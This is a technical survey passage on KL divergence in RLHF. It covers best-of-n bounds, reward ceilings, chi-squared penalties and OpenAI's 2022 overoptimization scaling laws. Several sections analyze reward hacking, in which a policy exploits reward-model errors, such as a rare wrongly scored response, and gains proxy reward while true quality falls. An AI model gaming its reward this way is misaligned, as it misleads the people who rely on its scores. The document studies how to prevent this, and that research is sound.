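The KL of best-of-n doesn't depend on response length, because the method selects among finished responses and only their ranks matter. Best-of-64 has a KL of 3.17 nats for both a one-line summary and a long essay, which works out to 0.066 nats per token for a 48-token summary and 0.003 for a 1,000-token essay. The sequence-level KL of a PPO policy, by contrast, tends to grow with length.

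The KL of best-of-n does not depend on the particular reward model because best-of-n uses rewards only to rank responses. Doubling all the rewards therefore changes nothing, unlike in KL-penalized training. Mroueh's proof uses an order-preserving map that turns draws from an exponential distribution into the rewards of the reference model's responses. The same map turns the largest of n exponential draws into the largest of n rewards. A one-to-one map does not change a KL divergence, so the problem reduces to comparing the maximum of n exponential variables with a single one.

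The KL of best-of-n therefore doesn't show whether selection improved the responses. If the reward were a fixed random number assigned to each possible response, best-of-64 would still have a KL of 3.17 nats, but the selected responses would on average be no better than the reference model's. The maximum reward achievable at a given KL is a separate question, discussed with Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

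### The formula as an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for several years, is an upper bound. The derivation assumed that each response has a negligible probability, but a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many responses, and some of them can be common. The same response may then turn up several times among the n draws, and the extra copies add no new options to choose from.

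To see the effect, take the three responses from the first section. A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model ranks them in that order, with C the best. Best-of-2 returns A only if both draws are A, which has a probability of 0.5² = 0.25. It returns A or B if neither draw is C, with a probability of 0.8² = 0.64, so B has 0.39. That leaves 0.36 for C. The KL is then

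0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.39 · ln(0.39/0.3) + 0.36 · ln(0.36/0.2) = −0.173 + 0.102 + 0.212 = 0.14

At n = 2, the formula gives 0.19. At n = 4, the true KL is 0.56 and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16, the true KL is 1.47 and the formula gives 1.84. At n = 64, best-of-n almost always returns C, so the true KL has reached its maximum of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 and keeps rising with n.

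The loss comes from grouping ranks that correspond to the same text. A covers every rank from 0 to 0.5, and in the idealized version best-of-2 would make ranks near 0.5 more likely than ranks near 0. Since all these ranks produce A, only their total probability matters. Mroueh generalizes the argument with the data processing inequality, a theorem that merging or relabeling outcomes never increases a KL divergence. His version also covers reward models that give different responses the same score, under a condition on how responses relate to their scores. Equality holds only in an idealized case with infinitely many responses and a continuous spread of rewards.

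If anything, the earlier papers therefore overstated the KL of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true curve of win rate against KL is at least as favorable as the published ones. They found that best-of-n came very close to the optimal policy in a small example with three outcomes. With the numbers above and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-2 also comes close, with an expected reward of 1.11 at 0.14 nats, compared with a maximum of about 1.13 at that KL.

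### When the gap matters

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the highest probability of any single response. If the most likely summary were 48 tokens long, with a typical probability of 0.7 per token, δ would be about 4 in 100 million, and the formula would be off by at most 0.02 nats at n = 512. If that summary were 24 tokens long, the bound would stay that small only up to about n = 8, although the actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

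The error grows large once n exceeds the inverse of the best response's probability. If that probability is 1%, the formula starts to fail badly at a few hundred samples, and each further doubling of n adds almost 0.7 nats to the calculated value but almost nothing to the true one. The problem is most obvious with short factual answers. Using Google's Gemma 9B model, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at about n = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" They chose these prompts by hand to illustrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

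Ties have a similar effect even when every response is long and unlikely. For example, a checker might mark solutions to a math problem as right or wrong, and the model might solve the problem a quarter of the time. If best-of-n picks at random among the correct solutions, the KL can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, however large n is, because the policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct solutions. At n = 16, the true KL is 1.32 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

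A related method draws responses until one passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues give its exact KL as ln(1/w), where w is the share of the reference's responses that pass. Accepting the top 10% gives a KL of 2.3 nats and takes ten draws on average. Best-of-26 has about the same KL and a slightly higher win rate, 96% instead of 95%, but it needs 26 draws.

The true KL of best-of-n can also rise in steps, while the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n rises smoothly. One example constructed by Beirami and colleagues has five possible outcomes. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The KL levels off near 1.4 nats, when the policy almost always returns the second-best outcome, and stays there until n is in the thousands. Then the policy begins to return the best outcome, and the KL climbs toward 9.2 nats.

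To track such behavior, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses both n and the reference model's probability for the winning response. For a very unlikely response, the estimate nearly equals the usual formula. For a common one, it levels off at the logarithm of one over the response's probability. It never exceeds the formula. They conjecture that its average is still an upper bound on the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but no one has yet proved it. A single estimate can be noisy if the best responses are rare, because it depends on whether one of them turned up.

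### The temperature of the candidates

Stiennon and colleagues drew their candidates at temperature 0.7, the same sharpening that OpenAI had applied in most of its 2019 experiments. The best-of-n formula gives the KL from the distribution that the n samples are drawn from, so their 1.2 nats for best-of-8 is measured from the sharpened distribution, not from the fine-tuned model at temperature 1. The 2020 study's PPO penalty, unlike the 2019 penalty, has no temperature adjustment, so the study's best-of-n and PPO KL values are probably measured from different distributions.

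The distance from the model at temperature 1 has an extra term:

KL(best-of-n || ref) = KL(best-of-n || sharpened) + average of ln [ sharpened(y) / ref(y) ]

where the average is over the responses that best-of-n returns. With n = 1 there is no selection and the formula gives zero, but the extra term is already positive. Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Temperature 0.7 changes these to 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, a KL of only 0.012 nats. Over 40 such tokens it comes to 0.46. Real models spread some probability over thousands of unlikely tokens, and there the effect can be much bigger. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and a thousand others share the rest equally, temperature 0.7 alone accounts for 0.50 nats at that position.

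The extra term can also be negative, when the reward model gives higher scores to responses that sharpening made rarer. If A, B and C are single-token responses and n is very large, best-of-n always returns C. Its KL is then 1.87 nats from the sharpened distribution but 1.61 from the original. For whole summaries, the term seems more likely to be positive, since most samples at temperature 0.7 consist largely of tokens that sharpening made more probable. If so, the choice of reference explains some of the difference in KL that Stiennon and colleagues found between PPO and best-of-n. Treating the best-of-n formula as an upper bound rather than an equality has the opposite effect, though it is probably small for summaries of this length.

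Temperature also complicates the human evaluations. For the final comparisons, the team sampled all models at temperature 0, so each model always chose the most likely next token. The 61% preference rate therefore applies only to that single summary per post, while the 18 nats in the table describe a policy that assigns probability to many summaries.

### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always picks the candidate with the highest score, even if the score is high only because the reward model made a mistake, and drawing more samples makes such a mistake more likely. Soft best-of-n draws the same n candidates but chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), where r is a candidate's score. As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, all candidates are almost equally likely to be chosen, which amounts to sampling from the reference model.

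If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, soft best-of-2 returns them with probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. Its KL is 0.05 nats and its expected reward is 0.95, compared with 0.14 nats and 1.11 for ordinary best-of-2. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the optimal policy of KL-penalized training at the same β, which has a KL of 0.32 nats. The KL of ordinary best-of-n approaches 1.61 nats.

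Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyzed what the soft version gains when the reward model is imperfect. They derived bounds on the KL and on the regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy, and identified conditions under which the soft version has a smaller regret bound than ordinary best-of-n. A smaller bound does not guarantee smaller regret, but in their experiments with several reward models, smoothing reduced overoptimization, especially when the reward model was poor.

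A drawback of soft best-of-n is that n no longer determines the KL, because the method uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. Changing the reward scale therefore changes the KL, as it does in training with a fixed β.

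## Anthropic's 2022 assistant and how much reward a given KL can buy

Engineers choosing a KL budget need some idea of how much reward they can gain within it. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for much of training, the gain in reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, so four times the KL came with about twice the gain. Later work explained this pattern as an upper limit on the gain at a given KL, which holds for any training method if very high rewards are rare enough.

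### Anthropic's training runs

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, as conversational assistants. At each turn of a conversation with a model, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses or, when trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The team trained reward models on these choices and then used PPO to train policies to write a single response at the end of a dialogue. As in InstructGPT, a response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred by people.

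The team made the reference model by context distillation rather than by fine-tuning on human-written answers. They recorded the next-token predictions of a 52-billion-parameter model given a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behavior, then trained each model to match those predictions without the prompt.

Bai and colleagues set β to only 0.001. The KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points would move a 50% preference to about 52.5%. They thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary. The runs had no KL budget, and the KL they reached depended mainly on how long and how fast they trained. Most runs limited responses to 128 tokens, so 100 nats would be about 0.8 nats per token for a full-length response.

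When the team plotted reward against the square root of KL, the curves were nearly straight for much of training. Policies of different sizes gave roughly parallel lines if they were trained and scored with the same reward models. The smaller policies were less stable, probably because the reward models had learned from the output of 52-billion-parameter models. If the lines really are parallel, researchers could use a training run with a small model to predict how much reward a large model would gain.

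The pattern concerns the reward model's score, which is not the same as quality. To test the difference, the team split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other only to check the results. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Crowdworkers also found less improvement between successive versions of the final assistant than the reward model predicted, partly because their conversations differed from the prompts used to measure the reward.

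### Why a square root

Bai and colleagues explained the pattern with an argument about small changes. Suppose training changes the probability of each response from ref(y) to ref(y) · (1 + ε · g(y)), where ε is small and g averages zero under the reference. Then

gain in reward = ε · Cov(r, g)

KL ≈ ½ · ε² · Var(g)

The KL has no term proportional to ε because it is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The reward has no reason to be flat there, since nobody had optimized the reference for it. Combining the two lines to remove ε gives

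gain ≈ ρ · σ · √(2 · KL)

Here σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the reference, and ρ is the correlation between a response's reward and the change in its probability. If that change rises linearly with reward, ρ is 1. If some of the KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward, such as different wording, ρ is lower. Parallel lines would mean that ρσ is about the same at every model size.

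But a KL of tens of nats is not a small change. Even at 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The argument may still work token by token, because 10 nats spread over 128 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token.

Bai and colleagues noted that the best-of-n results in OpenAI's 2020 study follow a similar curve, and suggested that reinforcement learning might change a model in much the same way as picking the best of several samples. They also guessed that the straight part of the curve might be where training makes existing behaviors more common without teaching new skills, and that the line might be an upper bound on the reward available at a given KL.

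### The ceiling for Gaussian rewards

The second guess turned out to be right under certain conditions, and the proof doesn't need small changes. The first section showed that

E[r] − β · KL(π || ref) = −β · KL(π || opt) + β · ln Z

Since KL(π || opt) can't be negative, any policy with a KL of K from the reference satisfies

E[r] ≤ β · K + β · ln Z

This holds for every positive β, whatever coefficient the training used, so we can choose the β that gives the tightest limit. Suppose rewards under the reference follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so β · ln Z equals μ + σ²/(2β). Subtracting μ from both sides gives

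gain ≤ β · K + σ²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest when β = σ/√(2K), which makes the two terms equal. Their sum is

gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

Mroueh proves this bound for all sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning those whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. He points out that a better algorithm can't exceed it. A higher bound requires a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails. For one class of rewards with moderately heavier tails, the bound is σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on the tail.

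With Gaussian rewards, the optimal policy of KL-penalized training achieves the largest possible gain in mean reward for its KL. Multiplying the Gaussian by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged, at a KL of σ²/(2β²). A KL of one nat therefore raises the mean reward by at most 1.4σ, four nats by 2.8σ and 100 nats by 14σ. By this formula, Anthropic's penalty did little to limit the KL of its policies. If σ were 1, the optimal policy at a β of 0.001 would have a KL of 500,000 nats, while the runs typically stayed below 100.

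Best-of-n gives a quick check, because its KL has a known formula and its average reward is the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws.

| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling σ√(2K) | Expected reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

Best-of-n reaches 91% to 94% of the ceiling in every row. It falls a little short because it always picks the highest-reward candidate, while the optimal policy raises probabilities smoothly with reward.

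For rewards that aren't Gaussian, σ in the bound can be larger than the standard deviation. In the first section's example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation under the reference is 0.78. At β = 1 the optimal policy raises the mean reward by 0.65 at a KL of 0.32 nats, slightly more than the 0.63 that the formula gives with σ = 0.78. This happens because high rewards are rarer than low ones, which gives the distribution a longer upper tail than a Gaussian with the same spread. For rewards confined to a fixed range, the bound always holds with σ set to half the range. In the example, half the range is 1, so the gain at this KL can be at most 0.80.

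### An exact formula for any reward distribution

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the inequality with an equation. For the optimal policy at a given β,

gain = β · [ KL(opt || ref) + KL(ref || opt) ]

The proof starts from the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference, which is r/β − ln Z. Subtracting its average under the reference from its average under the optimal policy gives the sum of the two KLs, which equals the gain divided by β. In the example at β = 1, the reverse KL of 0.32 and the forward KL of 0.33 add up to the gain of 0.65.

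Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple say that this disproves the square-root pattern, which seems too strong, because for Gaussian rewards the two KLs are equal and the formula again gives σ√(2K). The formula's advantage is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the reward distribution.

Researchers can also estimate the best possible reward at each KL before any training, by sampling responses from the reference and reweighting them, much as OpenAI did in 2019. The Apple team found that a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. They compared the estimated limit with actual results for Reddit summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model and safe answers to harmful requests from a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL. PPO and GRPO fell well below it, even with the best settings from an extensive search. By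 the small-change formula, much of the KL in those runs did not increase reward.

The comparison covers only the lower end of the KL range. The team used 10,000 samples per prompt, and reweighting them can't represent a policy more than 9.2 nats (ln 10,000) from the reference. OpenAI's final summarization policies were 14 and 18 nats away.

### How much preference data a budget needs

So far σ has described the reward model's own scores. What engineers want is a high gold reward, a score that stands for what people actually prefer. They have only a proxy reward, learned from a limited number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the number of comparisons limits the gain in gold reward. Their answer is

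gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula comes from a simplified model with a large pool of responses, each with an independent Gaussian gold reward. Each response is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. An annotator has compared M pairs of responses, which were chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The policy uses these comparisons to pick a relevant response. Its KL is measured from a base policy that has no information about rewards.

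The limit from K follows from the same argument as before. The limit from M comes from counting the relevant responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only average reward in expectation. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, whose expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln(2pM)). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response with average expected reward. The limit also holds when the annotators' choices are noisy.

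Suppose p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so the gain can't exceed 4.2σ, and KL beyond 8.7 nats doesn't raise that limit. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful KL budget rises to 11.0 nats and the limit rises about 12%, to 4.7σ.

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the KL budget in line with ln(pM), which adds about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles. Increasing it more slowly gives up some of the possible gain, and increasing it faster risks overoptimization.

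Engineers can't determine p, which stands for how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others, directly from a dataset. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, the useful budget would be about 2.3 nats smaller. The rule is therefore more helpful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

The theory also shows that a policy can get reasonably close to the ceiling. If the annotator compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, the policy can gain roughly σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are both large. For a fixed p and a very large M, this is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The gap can be wider for smaller datasets. With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the formula for the achievable gain gives 2.0σ, while the formula for the ceiling gives 4.2σ.

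The model explains why gains level off better than it explains why they fall. Its proof that the gain is achievable uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward then always equals the average gold reward, so optimizing harder can never lower the gold reward. A real reward model differs from this ideal, and the decline has to come from that difference.

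### Testing the data limit

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward to label the data. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts from a 4-billion-parameter assistant model, producing up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons, starting with 600 comparisons and adding more prompts at each step.

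For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 (a KL of about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They fitted this peak with a + b · f(M) for several functions f. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. √(ln M) also explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Reweighting the samples by exp(r/β), which imitates ideal KL-penalized training, gave nearly the same results.

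The evidence is strong that more data brings slowly diminishing gains, but weaker that those gains follow √(ln M) exactly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost a straight-line function of ln M. A statistical test could not distinguish the two for the smallest proxy, but it favored the square root for the larger proxies when labels were free of noise. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, the fits dropped to around 95% or 96%, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

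The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred, so they don't directly test the advice about setting a budget. The gold rewards weren't Gaussian either, and had a longer tail on the low side in the four prompts the team examined closely. A model produced all the labels, and the team trained no policies, so it's still unknown whether the formula holds for human judgements and PPO.

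### When a few scores are badly wrong

All these limits assume that extreme rewards are very rare. If a reward model's error never exceeds e, selecting on its score can do only limited damage. Mroueh's results imply that the gold gain of best-of-100 then differs from its proxy gain by at most 1.9e. But a reward model might be very wrong about a few strange responses.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines this case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and assumes the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every β, so the ceiling disappears.

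Take a response with a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰ that the reward model wrongly scores at 10,000, when ordinary scores are near zero. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL of

0.01 · ln(0.01/e⁻⁵⁰) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) = 0.454 − 0.010 = 0.44 nats

The policy's average proxy reward is higher by 100, but 99% of its responses are no better than before. If rewards were Gaussian with σ = 1, a gain of 100 would need a KL of at least 5,000 nats. The policy's KL is small because KL weights each response's log-ratio by how often the policy gives that response. A log-ratio of about 45 on one response in a hundred adds less than half a nat.

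Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, some policies have an average reward as high as we like and a KL as close to zero as we like. One such policy gives all responses scoring above some threshold t a combined probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. As t rises, the KL goes to zero, because in a heavy-tailed distribution the probability of scoring above t falls too slowly to keep the KL up.

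A KL penalty offers little protection in the example. At β = 0.1, a policy that always gives the bad response earns 10,000 points of reward and incurs a penalty of only 5 points. A KL limit works better, but a limit of 10 nats would still let the policy give the bad response about 21% of the time. Kwa and colleagues think that training to a target KL, as OpenAI did in 2019, would probably bring almost no real improvement if the errors are heavy-tailed.

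These results show which policies exist, but not whether training will produce them. A response with a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ will essentially never come up by chance during training, so PPO would have to reach it gradually, through similar responses that also score unusually well.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked much the same. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret, but random strings are weaker evidence of what a trained policy would write.

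Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the team also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to find attacks on chatbots. The best string scored only 2.2, and its probability under the Llama model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Selecting high-scoring ordinary responses would gain far more at the same KL.

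The search covered only two models and a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails. But on this evidence, errors like the one in the example are not typical of reward models.

But light-tailed errors alone don't make the KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as β falls if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Real errors are probably not independent. Suppose the reward model is accurate for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors for middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and selecting more strongly for reward doesn't improve quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why OpenAI found overoptimization in 2022 even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.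 They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for RLHF's success.

One remedy is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail, although Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading stocks. Another is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models, the loss from proxy error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as long as the models' errors average to zero. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share.

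### Chi-squared penalties

The other approach is to change the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π || ref) = Σ π(y)² / ref(y) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y)/ref(y), while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A policy that occasionally gives a response that is extremely unlikely under the reference model therefore has a huge chi-squared divergence. In the example with the wrongly scored response, chi-squared is about 5 × 10¹⁷ and KL is 0.44.

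The main argument for chi-squared is that it limits the effect of errors without assuming light tails. If s is the standard deviation of the reward model's error under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π − average error under ref ≤ s · √χ²

Engineers can hope to keep s small, because preference data usually come from the reference or a similar model. The wrongly scored response in the example is so rare under the reference that it adds almost nothing to s. With a chi-squared limit of 100, the response could add only about a millionth of a point to the average reward.

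*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this divergence in two algorithms. χPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, while χ²-RLHF keeps the usual reward model and can use a method such as PPO. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises linearly with reward and drops to zero for low enough rewards. If β were 1, the response scored at 10,000 would become about 5,000 times as likely, but its probability would still be near 10⁻¹⁸. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the factor would rise exponentially with reward and reach exp(10,000) for this response before rescaling.

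But chi-squared also penalizes useful changes heavily. Mroueh shows that for best-of-n it is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, which is about 49 at n = 100, where the KL is 3.6 nats. In general, χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1, so OpenAI's 2020 summarization policy, at 18 nats, had a chi-squared divergence of at least about 66 million. Labelers preferred that policy's summaries to human-written ones, yet no reasonable chi-squared limit would have allowed it. The guarantee for that policy would also be useless, because it allows an average error of more than 8,000 times s.

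In 2025, Audrey Huang and co-authors proved that best-of-n overoptimizes at large n when the reward model has a fixed error, and they proposed a chi-squared method to prevent it. Aminian and colleagues discuss this result and look for protection against this overoptimization without a chi-squared penalty, by studying an existing method called soft best-of-n. They still use chi-squared in their analysis to measure coverage, which is how much probability the reference gives to the high-reward responses that the best policy would produce.

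*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) keeps the KL term and adds the supervised fine-tuning loss as a second restraint. It proves that the trained policy's shortfall against a chosen comparison policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. The guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy and on that policy's KL from the reference. It contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the size of the reward range. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is probably too loose to help in choosing a KL budget.

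Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still penalize KL from a reference model. He adds that many other regularizers have appeared in papers and then been dropped from the next model in the same line of research, often because they had stabilized an experiment that researchers could later simplify.

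## PPO and best-of-n on one KL axis in OpenAI's 2022 study

OpenAI's 2020 study found that PPO needed a higher KL than best-of-n for summaries of about the same quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined this difference systematically by tracking response quality as each method moved away from the reference model and fitting a formula to each curve. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare how much optimization two algorithms have done. Lambert still presents the paper as the seminal work on overoptimization in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF Book course.

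### A reward model in place of labelers

Human judgements of so many policies would have been too expensive, so the team instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

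The reference was the same 1.2-billion-parameter model before this optimization. It was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's sample answers. The team shifted the gold scores so that the reference averaged 0, and rescaled them to a variance of 1. Except in one experiment, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the training objective did not limit the KL.

The paper gives an example of best-of-n sampling against a weak proxy with 12 million parameters. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single questions jump around like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages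 over many questions.

The setup leaves out the gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues added that the setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues wrote both laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL from the reference:

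best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

The team fitted the constants α and β separately for each method and reward model. This β is not the KL coefficient, which was zero in these PPO runs. In both laws, the α term alone would give the square-root growth that Anthropic saw in its 2022 assistant. The β term subtracts an amount that eventually exceeds the α term.

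The team chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results matched the prediction well.

The PPO law has weaker support because the team chose its form after seeing the curves. It also can't be right close to the reference, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) would fix the slope, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. Using a power of d instead required a third constant, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the result was nearly a logarithm.

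The team never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. With both methods, the scores eventually rose roughly linearly with d, but a linear fit was not accurate enough to predict them at higher KL.

### Where each curve peaks

Setting the slope of each law to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
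| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n. By the law itself, that is the value of d at the maximum, and the score there is α²/(4β).)

The paper shows its fitted constants only in graphs, so the following example uses invented ones. Let α be 0.8 and β be 0.2 for best-of-n, and let α be 0.36 and β be 0.12 for PPO. The laws then give these gold rewards:

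| KL (nats) | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 55 | – | 0.89 (peak) |
| 150 | – | 0.73 |

Gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and by n = 60,000 a third of the gain is gone. PPO needs 5.4 nats to reach the gold reward of 0.60 that best-of-n reaches at 1 nat, and 19 nats to reach 0.80. But PPO also overoptimizes more slowly, and is still improving at 10 nats, where best-of-n is well past its peak. For any choice of constants, gold reward returns to zero at 4 times the KL of its peak under the best-of-n law, and at about 7.4 times under the PPO law.

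Gao and colleagues plotted the two methods on separate KL axes because their ranges differ so much. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the setup with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and saw a similar difference in range. Their best-of-n experiments stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, while most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 nats. A KL of 8 nats was therefore near the highest they could practically reach with best-of-n, but many PPO runs reached it early.

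The KL at PPO's peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in either constant move the peak a lot. Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for PPO with every reward model size, while β fell as the reward model grew. In the example, lowering PPO's β from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from 55 nats to 181 and raises the gold reward there from 0.89 to 1.35. The same proportional change in β for best-of-n moves its peak only from 4 nats to 5.8. Setting a KL budget from a fitted PPO curve would therefore need a very accurate fit.

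### What moves the peak

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the constants changed less smoothly with data than with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. With 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

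A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. The team compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but KL works well as a scale for this comparison because the method and the reward model were the same.

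### Why the gold reward falls

Some shortfall is inevitable when a proxy contains noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gain in gold reward is a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward:

share = variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

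If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the peak. Gao and colleagues link this noise to the α term.

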